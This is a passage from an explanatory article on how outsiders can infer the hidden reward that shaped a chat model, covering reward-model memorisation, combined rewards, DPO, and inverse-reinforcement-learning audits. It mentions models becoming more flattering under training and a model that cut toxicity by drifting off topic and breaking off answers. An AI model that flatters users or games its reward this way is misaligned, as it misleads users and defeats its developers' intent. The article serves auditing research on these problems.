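If the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 90% after training on the pair but only 40% without it, the value is 50 percentage points. A high value means the reward model had to learn this pair individually, because the rest of the data favored the other response.

One of the datasets, PRISM, contains people's ratings of answers from 21 chat models. The reward models never received the chat models' names, but which chat model had written an answer was one of the strongest predictors of how the reward models handled a pair. They had learned to recognise the style of chat models that people tended to like. When people preferred another answer to one from these chat models, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair.

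In the other dataset, all the answers to a prompt came from the same chat model, so the reward models could not use authorship. They memorised pairs from participants with less formal education. Almost all of these participants had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their choice of topics. On both datasets, the reward models also relied too much on simple rules, such as preferring longer answers and answers that do what the user asks, so they had to memorise the exceptions, including good short answers and preferred refusals.

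These results come from small reward models, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Five runs without each pair give only a rough estimate, and the analysis finds associations, not causes.

A hidden reward model trained on other data is unlikely to share a trace such as that of a recruitment round. Traces of popular chat models could mislead an outsider more easily. If developers fine-tune a model on answers from a popular chat model, a public reward model may score the new model's outputs highly because they sound like the popular one, even if no reward encouraged that style. Conversely, a chat model's style may be unfamiliar to some reward models, such as OpenAssistant's, which were trained on messages written by people.

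### Why current models are harder cases

So far we have assumed that there was one hidden reward model to resemble. Many recent chat models have a more complicated history.

Developers often combine several rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. If training maximises a weighted sum

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

then a feature becomes more common because of its effect on the sum. Suppose one reward gives a compliment 1 point and another takes away 2 points for flattery, with equal weights. Compliments lose 1 point overall. A public reward model that perfectly matched the first reward would predict the opposite of what training encouraged.

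Some rewards come from a language model that scores answers against a written rubric, as in Meta's experiment on flattery. Two developers could use the same language model with different rubrics, and no one could detect the difference from a public reward model.

In other cases, such as the last stage of OLMo 2's training, a program checks the answer. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it is blunt or flattering, so any change in tone at this stage is a side effect. The rise in flattery that Yang and colleagues measured at this stage of OLMo 3's training may be an example.

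A model tuned with DPO has no separate reward model for an outsider to approximate. This can make the outsider's work easier if the model's preference pairs are public, as Tulu 3's are, because the outsider can train a reward model on the same pairs. That reward model is a closer substitute for DPO's implicit reward than one trained on other data, although it may generalise differently.

Finally, a habit can come from a reward used on an earlier model if developers trained the new model on the earlier one's outputs, as happened with GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. Scoring the new model's answers with a public reward model might correctly suggest that some reward once favoured the habit, but it would not show whose reward it was or when it had its effect.

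### How to make the inference stronger

Agreement between several reward models is better evidence than the preference of one, provided that they are unlike each other. Suppose three public reward models each have a 70% chance of sharing the hidden reward's preference about compliments, and that their errors are independent. If we had no other reason to expect a preference either way and all three favour compliments, the chance that the hidden reward did too is

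0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If the three always make the same errors, the chance stays at 70%. Many public reward models share a base model, and Skywork's pairs come from datasets that other developers also use. A good selection would therefore include different base models and preference data and, ideally, labels from both people and language models.

Public reward models share one of the biases described earlier but differ on another. The five in *One Bias After Another* came from three developers, and all favoured confident wrong answers over hesitant ones, so it is reasonable to suspect that many hidden reward models do the same. But the oldest reward model and several of the newer ones had opposite preferences on padded answers, so public reward models are little help in explaining why a current chat model writes at length.

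The reference model is one control. If it opens with compliments as often as the tuned model does, there is no increase for a hidden reward to explain. A second control is a model tuned without human preferences, such as one trained only on mathematics problems with checkable answers. If a public reward model's scores seem to explain that model's habits as well as they explain the preference-tuned model's, the scores probably reflect something general about tuned models.

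For models with open weights, a researcher can measure what tuning changed without any reward model. The researcher calculates the log-ratio of an answer with a compliment and of the same answer without it, then subtracts the second from the first. A difference of 1.1 means that tuning roughly tripled the odds of the version with the compliment relative to the plain one. A difference near zero means that tuning did not favour the compliment in this answer, regardless of how a public reward model scores it.

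Log-ratios can also help a researcher choose a reward model. The researcher can score many responses with several public reward models and use the test described earlier to see which model's scores track the log-ratios best. This measures how closely each reward model resembles the combined effect of tuning, which a benchmark score does not.

### Reconstructing the hidden reward

A researcher can try to infer a reward that would explain the tuned model's behaviour, instead of choosing a substitute. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. To test this method, researchers tune a model with a known reward, reconstruct the reward from the model's behaviour, and compare the reconstruction with the original.

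*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, reconstructed rewards from Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters that had been tuned to write less toxic text. The reconstructed rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with accuracies of 84% and 89%. These figures measure how well the rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the original reward. Both were slightly more accurate than the original, so they did not reproduce all its mistakes. The reconstruction also used sentences already labelled for toxicity, which an outsider studying an unknown reward would not have.

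Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, ran a more direct test. For each prompt, they took one response from the tuned model and four from the reference model, and trained a new network to tell which was the tuned model's. The network gives each response a score s, and its probability for response i is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

To see why this recovers a reward, suppose that response i came from the tuned model. The probability of drawing these five responses is then π(yᵢ|x) multiplied by the reference probabilities of the other four. This equals the ratio π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x) multiplied by the reference probabilities of all five. That last product is the same whichever response came from the tuned model, so it cancels:

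P(i) = [π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x)] / Σⱼ [π(yⱼ|x)/π_ref(yⱼ|x)]

The best possible scores are therefore the log-ratios, plus a constant for each prompt. If tuning reached its optimum, these scores equal the hidden reward divided by β, plus a constant. The method needs only samples of text, not the models' probabilities, and it produces a separate network that can score new responses.

Beigi and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of five known reward models. They then used each reconstructed reward to tune the original model again, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting model with the first tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 had no overall preference between the two models.

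| Hidden reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap in the top 10% | Win rate of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

These are good results for a method that uses no information about the reward. The overlap among the highest-scoring responses is especially useful, because over-optimisation tends to appear there. The reconstruction still puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and it needs a lot of data. With 5,000 pairs instead of 50,000, the rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

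Beigi and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features. In a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 suspect features, covering wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. They needed a set of known bad examples to find these features, so this step is better at explaining a known fault than at discovering a new one.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of a reconstructed reward during training. Eight of these versions classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating a range of plausible rewards instead of one. It starts with a wide range and narrows it over five rounds, each with new pairs of responses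 from the tuned and original models.

The narrowing made the reconstructed reward more useful for tuning. When Bou and colleagues tuned a model with the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward, without these faults. The estimated uncertainty was also larger for text unlike the training data, so researchers can use it to identify where not to trust the reconstruction.

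However, a narrow range can still be centred on the wrong reward. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a language model's internal features, and more data will narrow the range even if that assumption is false. Helpfulness was also harder to recover than toxicity. The reconstructed helpfulness reward ranked the tuned model's answer above the original model's only about 73% of the time, and increasing the language model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly helped.

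Each of these tests used one known reward. With a real chat model, the reconstruction would combine every reward with the side effects of training, because it learns whatever distinguishes the tuned model's responses from the reference model's. It also requires responses from the right reference model, which developers of most closed models do not release.
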